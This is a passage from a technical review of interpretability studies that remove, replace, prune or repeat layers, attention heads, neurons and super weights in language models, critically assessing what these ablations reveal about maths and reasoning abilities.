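Li and Subramani avoided the length problem by scoring only one token per answer. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, picking the right name to complete a sentence, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard parts of the ARC science test. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that made this cut in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when they remove the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

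$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

The main search method produced the average gaps mentioned earlier, 0.7 points for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks and 29.4 points for circuits made of single neurons. A second method gave 5.4 and 26.8 points. A task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks was therefore only a little more important to that task than the other tasks' circuits were.

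This seems to be because the circuits share most of their components. With the main search method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. For the same task, the two search methods found circuits that overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

The small gap may be partly a floor effect. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the circuits that the main method found in the two Gemma models, so a circuit of about 20 components would include most of the model's MLP blocks. Removing them would probably disable most of the model's abilities, and if every task falls to chance, the specificity gap has to be close to zero.

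Li and Subramani's more selective test reduces this concern. They kept only components that appeared in every example's circuit, then separated those shared by two tasks from those exclusive to one. For every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some components therefore seem especially important for arithmetic even when the answer is a single token, although the 25% loss shows that they also matter for other tasks.

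Neuron circuits were more specific than component circuits but varied more from one example to the next. A task's component circuit covered a median of 89% of the circuit for an individual example, while its neuron circuit covered 4%. Removing the name task's neuron circuit did not harm performance on that task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six component circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which suggests that it has a general function.

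A whole layer is larger than any of these components, since it contains an MLP block and many attention heads, so most layers probably serve more than one task. The results don't rule out a particular layer that is unusually important for maths, but a large maths loss is not enough to identify one.

### Reasoning-specific importance and its noise

Mishra tried to separate attention heads' importance for reasoning from their general importance, using GSM8K and four models. Two were DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. Mishra replaced each head's output with its average and counted the head as important if the loss on a chosen set of tokens rose sharply.

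The choice of tokens on which importance is measured matters a great deal. Once the model has written its reasoning, it usually only has to copy the final answer from it. The loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability of at least 99.6% per token. When Mishra removed the reasoning from the prompt, the loss rose by between 1.24 and 1.65. Measuring importance on the answer tokens with the reasoning in the prompt therefore gives almost no information about which heads produced the reasoning.

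To see whether this affected pruning, Mishra ranked the heads by their importance for either the answer tokens or the reasoning tokens and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Mishra removed the same number of heads under each ranking, enough to halve accuracy under the reasoning-token ranking. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the model lost under the answer-token ranking.

| Model | Heads removed | Repeats | Extra loss (points) | 95% interval |
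|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 5 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Instruct, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 5 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| Distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | 3 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Instruct, 7B | 118 of 784 | 3 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The performance loss is clear in the smaller models. The tests of the 7B models are underpowered and do not establish whether there is a loss. For the distilled 7B model, the three repeats gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points. Mishra had predicted a greater loss in models where a single head received most of the answer-token importance, but the results did not support this.

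To test whether heads are specific to reasoning, Mishra subtracted each head's importance for comparable non-reasoning text from its importance for reasoning. The resulting "reasoning-specific" ranking differed from the raw ranking about as much as it differed between two halves of the data (a ratio of 0.97 to 1.08). This measure is too noisy to show whether reasoning-specific heads exist.

A more reliable control used the model's own reasoning with the words shuffled, which destroys the argument but keeps the length and the kinds of token the same. Rankings from two halves of the shuffled data had a correlation of 0.983. With this control, the reasoning-specific ranking had a correlation of 0.509 with raw importance. The overlap among the top heads was 0.71 to 0.79, above the 0.7 limit Mishra had set in advance for calling the two sets separate.

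The overlap narrowly failed at its lower end, and a correlation of 0.509 is consistent with considerable differences. Shuffled text is also much harder to predict than ordinary reasoning, so the control matches length and vocabulary but not difficulty. The result supports a large shared component but does not show that reasoning-specific and general importance are the same.

Mishra also tested MLP neurons. Removing the 1% with the highest reasoning-specific importance raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the 1% with the highest raw importance. The difference persisted at 5% and 10%, and removing random neurons raised the loss by less than 0.1. But the raw ranking selects neurons because removing them harms reasoning, so it should do well on this measure. Testing specificity would also require measuring how much removing each group harms other tasks.

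Importance was also impossible to measure reliably for single neurons. Their median effect was 0.000024, below a measurement floor of 0.0001. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

Mishra explains this by cancellation between neurons. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 cases, but the summed effects of removing each neuron separately were negative in all 50. Cancellation may be real, but the separate effects were so small that a slight measurement bias could also make the sums negative. A layer of the 1.5B distilled model has 8,960 MLP neurons, so this problem does not prevent researchers from measuring the effect of removing a whole layer.

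Mishra limits the specificity and neuron findings to one model family. The pruning result is also narrow, since all four models derive from Qwen2.5 and were tested only on GSM8K.

### Unreadable, unfinished and wrong answers

Damage to a model's writing can lower its maths score even if its reasoning is intact. Mishra therefore reported separately how often the output had a usable format. The format was usable more than 97% of the time after pruning by reasoning-token importance, but only 56–64% of the time after pruning by answer-token importance.

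Format failure probably can't explain the whole difference in accuracy. The extra losses were 27.6 points for the distilled model and 32.2 points for the instruction-tuned model, and 36–44% of the outputs were unreadable. If format were the only problem, at least 63% of the distilled model's unreadable answers and 73% of the instruction-tuned model's would have to contain a correct solution. Those rates are about as high as the intact models' accuracy, 63% and 74%.

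Without such a check, even a very large drop is hard to interpret. Removing one prominent head lowered GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller distilled model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the larger one. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, partly because the experiment did not distinguish lost reasoning from broken output. Repeating a layer can also raise a score just by repairing the output format.

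A model can fail a long reasoning task by never reaching an answer. Wang and colleagues counted an output as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. In Qwen3-8B, the share of looping outputs rose from 0.1 to 0.4 after the first pruning method removed one layer, and to 1.0 after it removed two. They used another language model to judge the answers so that an unusual format would not count as an error, but a judge can't find a correct answer in an output that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit.

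After further training on worked solutions, the pruned models almost never looped, but they were still much less accurate than the intact models, so looping was not their only problem. One task was to find the least prime $p$ for which $p^2$ divides $n^4 + 1$ for some $n$, and then the least positive $m$ for which $p^2$ divides $m^4 + 1$. The correct values are $p = 17$ and $m = 110$. Before the extra training, a pruned version of s1.1-7B found $p = 17$ but then repeated one statement about 17 over and over. After the training, it completed a solution but wrongly gave $p = 11$ and the answer 5.

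The training also restored some visible reasoning habits. The intact s1.1-7B averaged 2.2 self-checks per AIME24 solution. This fell to 0.9 after the first method removed one layer and returned to 2.3 after training. The rate of backtracking also recovered. A model can therefore produce readable text that looks like careful reasoning even after losing much of its ability to solve the problems.

### Designing a fair comparison task

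A good comparison task is vulnerable to general damage in the same ways as the maths test but does not need the ability under study. Damasceno describes a similar principle for comparing verbal with non-verbal memory. The two tests should require the same kind of remembering, such as recall or recognition, and differ only in the material.

To match a maths test with 200-token solutions, researchers could ask the model to write lists of 20 familiar facts, each about ten tokens long, and count a list as correct only if every fact is right. If the intact model scores 80% on maths, it should also score about 80% on the lists. This requires facts that it gets right about 98.9% of the time, since $0.989^{20} \approx 0.80$. Baseline scores well below 100% and well above chance leave room to see both small and large losses.

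Two tests with the same average accuracy can still differ in the difficulty of their individual questions. One might contain questions that the model always gets right and others that it always gets wrong, while the other contains many that it gets right only some of the time. Researchers could match the tests on how reliably the intact model succeeds by running it several times on each question. They should also check the length of the model's actual answers, because the same instruction can produce very different lengths on different tasks.

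The prompts should have the same number of solved examples, the same token limit and the same instruction for marking the final answer. Accepting a correct phrase anywhere in the answer for one task but only a final number for the other would make scoring more lenient on one task than on the other. The researcher records whether each output is correct, wrong but readable, unfinished or unreadable. Extracting the last number in a text is not enough, because an unfinished solution may then be counted as a wrong answer.

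The table gives an invented result in % of answers.

| Task and model | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, intact | 80 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Maths, layer removed | 30 | 62 | 4 | 4 |
| Fact lists, intact | 80 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Fact lists, layer removed | 72 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

Scores fall by 50 points on maths and 8 points on the fact lists, a difference of 42 points. The share of unfinished or unreadable answers rises by 6 points on both tasks, so it can't explain the difference. Answer length probably doesn't explain it either, because the lists are as long as the maths solutions.

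The lists still differ from maths because each fact can be right even if the previous one is wrong. A second comparison task could require the model to follow a chain of names through a table, where each lookup depends on the one before. If removing the layer harms performance on this task as much as on maths, the layer may be needed to carry results from one step to the next rather than to do arithmetic.

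## Replacement values, spreading damage and self-repair

Even with a fair comparison task, some of the damage may come from how researchers removed the layer. Nepal and colleagues zeroed the layers that turned out to be critical for maths, so later layers received a residual stream of a kind that may never have occurred in training. A different replacement for the missing output might have done less harm. Later layers can also spread the damage or repair it before it reaches the answer.

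### Four replacement values

Write $A(x)$ for a layer's output on input $x$, $M(x)$ for the intact model's prediction, and $M(x, a)$ for the prediction when researchers replace $A(x)$ with $a$. The four usual replacements are

$$a_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad a_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}[A(X')], \qquad a_{\text{resample}} = A(X'),$$

$$a_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(X, a), M(X)\bigr).$$

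Here $X'$ is another random input from the same task, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered prediction is from the intact one. Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, limits this search to 1,000 steps and ends it earlier if the loss on held-out examples stops improving.

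None of these replacements depends on the current input, so each removes everything the layer's output conveyed about that input. Li and Janson call this deletion. A replacement can do further harm by "spoofing", or giving later layers information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the stream. Researchers want to measure the effect of deletion. All four methods delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation comes from spoofing.

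In theory, no other replacement of this kind can cause a lower average loss than the optimal constant. Resampling can't do better because it amounts to picking a constant at random. In practice, gradient descent may not find the optimal constant.

The difference is easiest to see when the stream is a single number. Suppose a model answers "yes" if this number is above zero after a certain layer, and "no" otherwise. "Yes" is correct for half of the questions. Layers P and Q are two possible versions of that layer. Layer P receives −8 when the correct answer is "yes" and −12 when it is "no", and adds 9, 10 or 11 at random. It only shifts the number into the range that the final step can use. Layer Q always receives −10, and adds 12 for "yes" and 8 for "no", so it supplies the answer. Both layers add 10 on average. The table gives the model's accuracy.

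| Replacement | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 100% | 50% |
| Resampled output | 100% | 50% |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 50% |

Zeroing layer P leaves −8 or −12, so the model always answers "no", even though the stream still contains the answer. Adding P's mean output instead gives 2 or −2, and every answer is correct. Zero ablation alone can't distinguish P, which does upkeep, from Q, which the task depends on.

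The mean can be an abnormal value too. If a layer always adds either −5 or 5, its mean may be 0, which it never produces. Resampling avoids this, but it can push the model towards the other input's answer.

Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods was therefore spoofing.

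The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. The reference ranking came from replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation. These results come from one small model and one simple task, and the method doesn't always matter so much. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their circuit experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

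A constant fitted to one task can also hide part of a layer's role. If every prompt is an addition problem, the mean or optimal constant may give later layers the information that the task is addition. A layer that detects addition problems would then look unnecessary. Averaging over a mixture of tasks would remove that information but would cause more spoofing.

### How early damage spreads

A disturbance to an early layer passes through more layers before it reaches the answer. If $\delta_l$ is a small change to the stream entering layer $l$, the change entering the next layer is approximately

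$$\delta_{l+1} \approx (I + J_l)\,\delta_l,$$

where the matrix $J_l$ describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The identity matrix $I$ represents the additive path, which passes the disturbance on unchanged. If every layer made the disturbance 5% longer, it would grow 4.3-fold over 30 layers but only 1.3-fold over five. If every layer made it 5% shorter, about a fifth would remain after 30 layers. Early disturbances therefore do more damage through spreading only if later layers amplify them on balance.

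Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, tested parts of DistilBERT, a small six-layer model, on recognising names in text. They removed small weights, added noise, shuffled connections, and replaced weights with their signs. The earliest parts were the least robust, while the deeper parts worked as well with only the signs as with the full weights. They suggest that early disturbances grow through the later layers, but say the effect could be more complicated. The experiment covered only the first and last transformer layers, the position embeddings and the output layer, so it doesn't show whether robustness rises steadily with depth. Reducing weights to their signs may also disturb some layers more than others.

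Spreading alone doesn't explain why layer 0 matters so much. When *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* removed layers one at a time, only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely raised perplexity. If damage depended mainly on how many layers follow, removing layer 1 should be almost as harmful as removing layer 0. Lad and colleagues argue that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, and that without it the rest of the network can't use the current token properly. If so, layer 0 does a specific computation that all tasks need, including maths.

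### Massive activations and super weights

Some early layers also supply a few enormous numbers that later layers rely on. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a number in the stream whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In the paper's short example, Llama 2 7B has at most four among roughly 40,000 numbers. The largest is over 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. These massive activations appear suddenly at layer 1 (counting from 0), on the first token and the first full stop or line break, and stay almost constant until the last few layers.

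Sun, Chen and colleagues set only these numbers to zero or to their average values in the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five tests, where guessing would score about 40%.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
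| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. The massive activations behave like the output of layer P in the example above, because the model needs them to be present but not to vary with the input. Later attention layers concentrate on the tokens that carry them, which adds a nearly fixed term to the attention output. Skipping the layer that creates them would probably ruin the model's score on a maths test, but also on most other tests.

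Mean ablation helps only if the average preserves these numbers. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only on the first token, and the largest averages about −1,278. Averaged over 4,096 token positions, that comes to only −0.3, so using one average for all positions would do nearly as much harm as using zero. Using a separate average for each position solves the problem in this model, but would not fully solve it in Llama 2 7B, where the numbers also occur on the first full stop, which can come anywhere.

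Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to single weights, which they call super weights, in the MLPs of early layers. The locations of these weights agree with the earlier findings. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the super weight is in layer 1 and writes to dimension 2,533 of the residual stream, one of the two dimensions in which Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations.

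Zeroing one weight, called the "super weight", in layer 2 of the original Llama 7B lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised WikiText perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, left accuracy at 69.2%. Without the super weight, the model put more probability on common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

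The drop in accuracy varied greatly between tests. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5% on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, but only from 78.7% to 59.9% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. A researcher who ran only these two tests might wrongly conclude that the weight was specific to predicting words.

Massive activations may not explain all of this damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but put the massive activation back, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%. Even that average may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places although perplexity was still 721. The matching scores look like a copying error.

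Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the listed super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on the four-option ARC-Easy test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can hardly predict text may still rank four answers fairly well, so comparing maths with a multiple-choice test can make general damage look specific to maths.

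Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that removing super weights doesn't make every model collapse. But Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and a super weight need not be the largest weight. These five models may therefore have super weights that Subramanian and colleagues didn't zero.

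A component can have a general role even if removing it harms maths more than other tasks. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in mixture-of-experts models, the type Mixtral belongs to, removing a very small number of the alternative MLPs seriously worsens the model's output, especially its mathematical reasoning.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a useful component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention or MLP part at a time with its output on other prompts.

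For each replacement they compared two effects on the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is its score before conversion into a probability. The direct effect is the change when all later outputs stay as they were in the intact model. The total effect also includes the response of later layers:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{response of later layers}.$$

Suppose the attention part of one layer adds 2.0 to the logit for "baseball". If researchers remove it and later layers make up 1.4, the logit falls by only 0.6, and the model may still answer correctly. Later layers restore 70% of the lost logit in this example, which is about the average McGrath and colleagues found for the middle of the network.

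Part of the response came from other attention layers. When the researchers removed the attention output at layer 18 in one example, attention at layer 20 contributed more than usual. They called this the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation. Only the attention response looks like a backup, since the MLPs had less to suppress.

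Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. The experiment covered short factual answers and didn't remove whole layers, so the 70% figure may not apply to a layer that matters for maths. Early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect, because damaging them acted mainly through later layers.

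Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related process in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. The pattern developed during pre-training and was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

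They then varied the size of a layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal value. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed it, the next layer's output tended to point in the same direction as the missing contribution, most clearly in early layers. This looks like immediate self-repair, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a contribution is far from normal operation and that a separate mechanism may be responsible. They also didn't measure how much accuracy this response preserves.

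Their analysis of the matrix $J$ shows how a layer can both repair and spread damage. If $J$ multiplies a disturbance by $\lambda$ along some direction, the next layer receives $1 + \lambda$ times the original disturbance. Where neighbouring layers corrected each other, $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5 for the main directions of the earlier layer's output. The later layer therefore cancels some parts of a disturbance almost completely and makes others about 1.5 times as large.

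Correction was also more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 corrections between neighbouring layers, while the word "sustainability" triggered 7.6. Maths solutions contain many numbers and line breaks, so later layers may respond differently to the same ablation on maths than on trivia. Some of the difference in ablation effects between tasks could therefore come from differences in repair, though nobody seems to have tested this.

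### Deleting and reordering whole layers

The best-known tests of how well models tolerate losing layers date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy. Changes to the first and last layers did the most harm. Swapping two middle layers usually did less harm than deleting one.

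Results on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA followed the same pattern, and Lad and colleagues don't identify one as the most affected. None of these benchmarks requires a written solution, so the results provide little evidence about long reasoning.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues changed longer runs of middle layers in Llama 2. Reversing or shuffling the layers lowered scores gradually and did less harm than skipping them, so the layers were still useful in the wrong order. Scores fell fastest on GSM8K and ARC's science questions, and more slowly on tests that rely more on everyday knowledge and language, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Sun and colleagues inferred that reasoning depends more on the order of layers. GSM8K also requires the longest answers, so part of its decline may come from compounding errors.

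A swap can also serve as a rough second disturbance in a perturbation contrast, because it gives later layers an unfamiliar stream without removing the layer's computation. But it may disturb the stream by a different amount than deletion does, so it can't replace a matched control.

### Exposing false positives and false negatives

The earlier experiments on Llama's layers 15 and 18 all skipped or zeroed those layers. A useful next step would be to replace each layer's output with its mean over other maths problems, computed separately for each token position, and then with the optimal constant. If accuracy returned nearly to normal, the layer would mainly be supplying something common to all maths problems, and the original drop in accuracy would be a false positive for problem-specific reasoning.

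Replacing a layer's output while holding later layers at their normal outputs can show whether the damage has spread. If the total effect is large but the direct effect is close to zero, the loss comes through later layers. The layer may still do more than upkeep, because a layer that computes a carried digit for a later layer to use would give the same result. Replacing the layer's output with its output on a sum with a different carry could help tell the two apart.

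Redundancy calls for removing layers together. If $D(i)$ is the accuracy lost without layer $i$, and $D(i,j)$ the accuracy lost without both $i$ and $j$, their interaction is

$$D(i,j) - D(i) - D(j).$$

The table gives invented losses, in points, for a model that scores 80% when intact.

| Relationship | Without $i$ | Without $j$ | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can replace the other | 2 | 3 | 45 | 40 |
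| Separate contributions | 10 | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steps of one calculation | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |

Removing layers one at a time would make the first pair look unimportant. A large positive interaction reveals the redundancy if random pairs of layers don't usually show one too. A negative interaction is harder to interpret, because a floor effect can also produce one.

Removing layers together can also show that they are dispensable. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, some models lost up to half of their layers with little harm to question answering, after a small amount of retraining. If each layer had seemed dispensable only because the others compensated for its loss, removing them together should have ruined the scores, unless the retraining rebuilt what they did. In the model with logic-like units described earlier, by contrast, removing all the blocks together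 did more damage than the sum of the separate removals.

A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 groups of three, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. The corrections Patrawala and colleagues observed suggest starting with the 31 neighbouring pairs. Pairs two layers apart should come next, because in the Hydra example the replacement was two layers away from the removed attention layer.

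## What changes when layers are run twice

Some researchers repeat layers to find where a model reasons. They argue that if running a block twice improves the model's reasoning, the block performs that reasoning, because the weights are unchanged and the second pass adds only the block's own computation.

If a model improves when a block of layers is run twice, that looks like better evidence of the block's role than a loss would be. Almost any large disturbance can make a model worse, but few make it better, so generic fragility can't explain an improvement. Still, better reasoning after a repeated block doesn't show that the block does the reasoning. The second pass might instead clean up the residual stream in a way that improves the reasoning done in other layers.

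### Ng's search for circuits

Ng's experiment on Qwen2-72B is the best-known case. Ng compared the model's 3,240 possible blocks on two probes of 16 questions each. In one, the model did difficult arithmetic without written working, such as the cube root mentioned earlier, and in the other it judged how strongly people in a short scene felt certain emotions. The two skills have little in common, so a block that improved both when run twice might do something more general than arithmetic.

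Repeating layers 45 to 51 improved the model's scores on five of the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The relative gains were largest on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories (17.7%), and on hard competition maths (8.2%). The score for following instructions fell by about 2%. The gains might not hold under stricter controls.

Repeating a single layer mostly didn't help. Ng reasoned that if each middle layer improved the stream slightly on its own, running any one of them twice should help a little. Since only longer blocks helped, Ng inferred that the middle layers form circuits, groups of neighbouring layers that carry out a complete operation and work only as a unit. A block that is too short would repeat only part of an operation, and one that is too long would include part of the next.

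A simpler explanation for the failure of single layers is that the effect of repeating one may be too small to detect with 16 questions. Repeating one layer out of 80 adds about 1% to the computation, while repeating seven adds about 9%.

Ng's 2026 follow-up on Qwen3.5-27B also found an exception. Repeating layer 10 alone improved the model's maths. The hypothesis could explain this if layer 10 is a complete circuit by itself, but it would then allow circuits of any length, and the failure of most single layers would no longer be evidence for it.

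### Blocks that can use their own output

A competing explanation is that a block tolerates repetition when its output has much the same form as its input. If $G$ maps the stream $h$ entering the block to the stream leaving it, running the block twice computes $G(G(h))$. The block must then be able to process $G(h)$, which it never received in training, and the later layers must be able to use the result. Both are more likely if $G(h)$ resembles $h$ in length, direction and the way it encodes information. If this explanation is right, a search for blocks that benefit from repetition might mainly find places where the stream keeps the same form.

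Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, tested this in Qwen3-8B. They took every possible block of its 36 layers, 666 in all, and measured how accuracy on six subject areas of MMLU-Pro changed when they skipped the block and when they repeated it. They also compared the token probabilities that the model's state implies at each depth. For two depths with distributions $P$ and $Q$, they used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which up to a constant factor is

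$$\sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} + \sum_t Q(t) \log \frac{Q(t)}{P(t)}.$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The two sets of results divided the layers at the same points. The distributions changed sharply at layer 6, and skipping or repeating a block that spanned this point ruined accuracy. Beyond layer 25, the distributions were similar to one another, and skipping layers did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 gave the largest improvement.

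A change in the state's form can explain the failures at layer 6 without reference to reasoning. If a block spans the point where the form changes, skipping it sends the early form to layers that need the later one, and repeating it sends the later form back to layers that need the early one. Blocks that fail under both disturbances are good candidates for generic fragility. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found that layer 6 was one of the three layers whose removal most reduced this model's GSM8K score. Part of that loss may come from the change of form rather than from missing arithmetic.

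The other two layers that stood out on GSM8K were 23 and 35. None of the three is in the block that gave the best result when repeated, so removal and repetition point to different parts of the same model. This is only a rough comparison, because the tests differed and GSM8K requires a written solution.

Westerhoff and colleagues call their result correlational, and it covers one model and one benchmark. Their measure of form is also indirect, because two states can imply similar tokens while encoding other information differently. Similar form can explain only why a model tolerates a second pass. For the score to improve, the repeated computation must also be useful. A layer that changed nothing could process its own output, but repeating it would not raise the score.

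### Losses from repetition

If gains are ambiguous, losses are more so. The table shows what a second pass would do to four invented layers.

| What the layer does | Part of the reasoning? | Effect of a second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the carried 1 to the tens | Yes | Harm: it adds the 1 twice, so 47 + 63 gives 120 |
| Follows one link in a chain of names | Yes | Gain, if the chain has another link to follow |
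| Converts tokens into the form that later layers use | No | Harm: the state is already in that form |
| Rescales the stream to a fixed length | No | None |

Running a layer twice can lower performance whether or not the layer contributes to reasoning. Some reasoning steps are correct only if the model performs them once, so repeating a layer can lower performance on a task even when the task depends on that layer.

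The loss from repeating a single layer is more useful when compared with the loss from removing it. If the layer's second update is about as large as its first, repeating the layer changes the residual stream about as much as removing it does, so the comparison roughly controls for the size of the change. If the model then fails at maths when the layer is removed but not when it is repeated, this is some evidence that maths depends on what the layer computes.

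### Early and late blocks in CircuitProbe

Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, accepts that blocks which improve reasoning when repeated are "reasoning circuits", and tries to predict where they are without a search. The method runs a small set of texts through the model and records how each layer changes the residual stream. It looks for an early block, 10–25% of the way through the model, where the size of the change stops varying much from layer to layer, and for a block in the last 15% that makes unusually large changes.

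Neither pattern requires the model to solve a reasoning problem. In a small Qwen model, ten texts of any kind gave the same starting layer for the early block as 50 texts did, and in two Qwen models the starting layers were the same in English, Hindi, Chinese and French. Panuganti concludes that the circuits are structural and form during pre-training. These results fit the rival reading at least as well, because the early pattern marks the depth at which the stream settles into a steady form.

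Panuganti then repeated blocks in six models and tested them on 250 questions, 100 from GSM8K and 150 from three BBH tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Intact | Block repeated | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.2B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
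| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more, but only TinyLlama's change is clearly larger than sampling error. For scores near 50%, the difference between two independent runs of 250 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, although reusing the same questions probably makes the standard error smaller here. Oddly, the 1.5B Qwen model also beat the 7B one by almost 10 points, which suggests that the scores partly reflect something other than reasoning, such as how the models write their answers.

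Model size is unlikely to be the deciding factor, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-72B both improved in the experiments above. The choice of block may matter more. Ng's block is 56–64% of the way through the model, whereas Panuganti's are near the beginning or the end.

Mistral's results also depend heavily on the test. Repeating layers 2 to 4 raised its score on a narrow reasoning probe from 29.4% to 70.6%, although Mistral lost 5.6 points on the broader test. The probe's reported scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, so it probably had 17 questions, and the gain would be seven more correct answers. Extending the block to layers 2 to 6 lowered the score to 23.5%, or four correct answers. Panuganti takes such sharp boundaries as a sign of distinct circuits. A fall from twelve correct answers to four is unlikely to be chance, but a block would also have a sharp boundary if its last layers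 changed the form of the residual stream.

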